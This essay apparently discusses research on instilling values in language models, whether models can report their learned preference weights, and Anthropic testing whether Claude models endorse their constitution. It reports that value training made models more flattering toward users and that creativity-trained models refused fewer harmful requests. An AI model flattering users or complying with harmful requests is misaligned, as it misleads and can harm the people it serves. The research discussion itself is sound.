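In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil values in language models. They define a value as a behavioural trait that a model can express in text, such as empathy or honesty. They took existing sets of paired answers, selected pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value, and trained models to favour that answer. They did this for 15 values in eight models, then had the models write about political issues.

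Training worked best when combined with an instruction to express the value. In one model that had already been trained as an assistant, the chosen value appeared in 2.8 per cent of texts at first, 4.5 per cent after training alone, 42.9 per cent with the instruction alone and 48.8 per cent with both. Most of the change in that model therefore came from the instruction.

Related values changed too. A model trained and instructed to express creativity also expressed innovation, and one trained for justice also expressed fairness. This resembles the experiment in which Maio and his colleagues praised certain values to students, who then also rated similar values higher. But "justice" and "fairness" mean nearly the same thing, so the model may have written about one value in words that fit both labels.

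Other side effects are harder to explain this way. Models trained for empathy or honesty refused more harmful requests, while those trained for creativity refused fewer, even fewer than models trained for violence or deception. Training for any of the 15 values made the models' language more validating towards users. A developer who trains a model to be more creative may therefore also make it less cautious and more flattering.

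### Whether models can report what they favour

If training can change a model without anyone intending it, it would be useful if the model could describe the change. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can do so, using a method like one that co-author Morris used to study how people choose homes. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats. For each character they picked five random weights between –100 and +100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and used them to work out the character's choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

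The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weight each model gave to each attribute, which is what "value" means here. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing as that character.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers set and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
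| The same, after training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the fine-tuned model used and weights the original model reported | 0.10 | –0.01 |

The original models could hardly guess the weights at all (bottom row), so the fine-tuned models were not relying on common sense. They also could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations. Examples of correct reports about some characters improved the models' reports about other characters and about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

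A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the reports unexplained. Fine-tuning might also have taught the models both to act on a preference and to describe it at once, without the models observing anything about themselves. Plunkett and his colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, and they did not ask whether a model considered any of the weights worth having.

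### Endorsing values that came from training

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants the Claude models it develops to have. "Values" here means something closer to the ideals of a person's character than to the weight someone gives each feature when choosing between flats. The document gives Claude reasons for these values as well as instructions. In it, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse the values as its own after careful reflection, and asks to hear about any disagreement.

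Anthropic has tested whether its models endorse the document. According to a web page also called *Claude’s Constitution*, the company showed the full text to four models and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the text and what it would change. Claude Mythos Preview began its answer with "yes" every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed the text, after discussing tensions in it. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in only 48 per cent of its answers, and Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent.

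Anthropic trained the models on the constitution. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses it to generate further training data, including rankings of possible answers, and several Claude models are among its listed contributors. If the same training would have led the models to endorse a worse document, their endorsement is little evidence that the constitution's values are good. This objection is a debunking argument, and Anthropic accepts in the constitution that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that Anthropic has got things right.

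One reply is that human upbringing raises the same doubt. Parents teach children both values and how to judge them, and Strawson's regress suggests that nobody can choose all the standards they use. If this makes a model's endorsement worthless, it seems to make most people's worthless too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks values can be a person's own only if nobody else instilled them. But it does not make the model's endorsement any better as evidence, and it gives people a reason to be more suspicious of their own.

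Developers can also shape a language model's values more closely than most parents can shape a child's, because they can rank thousands of the model's possible answers to a question about values and reward the ones they like. But the model also learns from books by people who disagree with its developers, as a child may learn from a neighbour or a library.

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people both sensible and perverse rules, and people dropped the perverse ones more readily. Developers could run a similar experiment to make a model's endorsement more informative, by training copies of the model on constitutions with a serious flaw added, such as a rule that promises to foreigners do not count. If the copies endorsed the flawed versions just as often, their endorsement would mean little. If they kept objecting to the flaw despite the training, their approval of the rest would count for more.

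Anna cannot grow up again with a different father, but she can ask her friend at the garden centre, who had a different father, whether putting a client dinner before a birthday makes sense to her.
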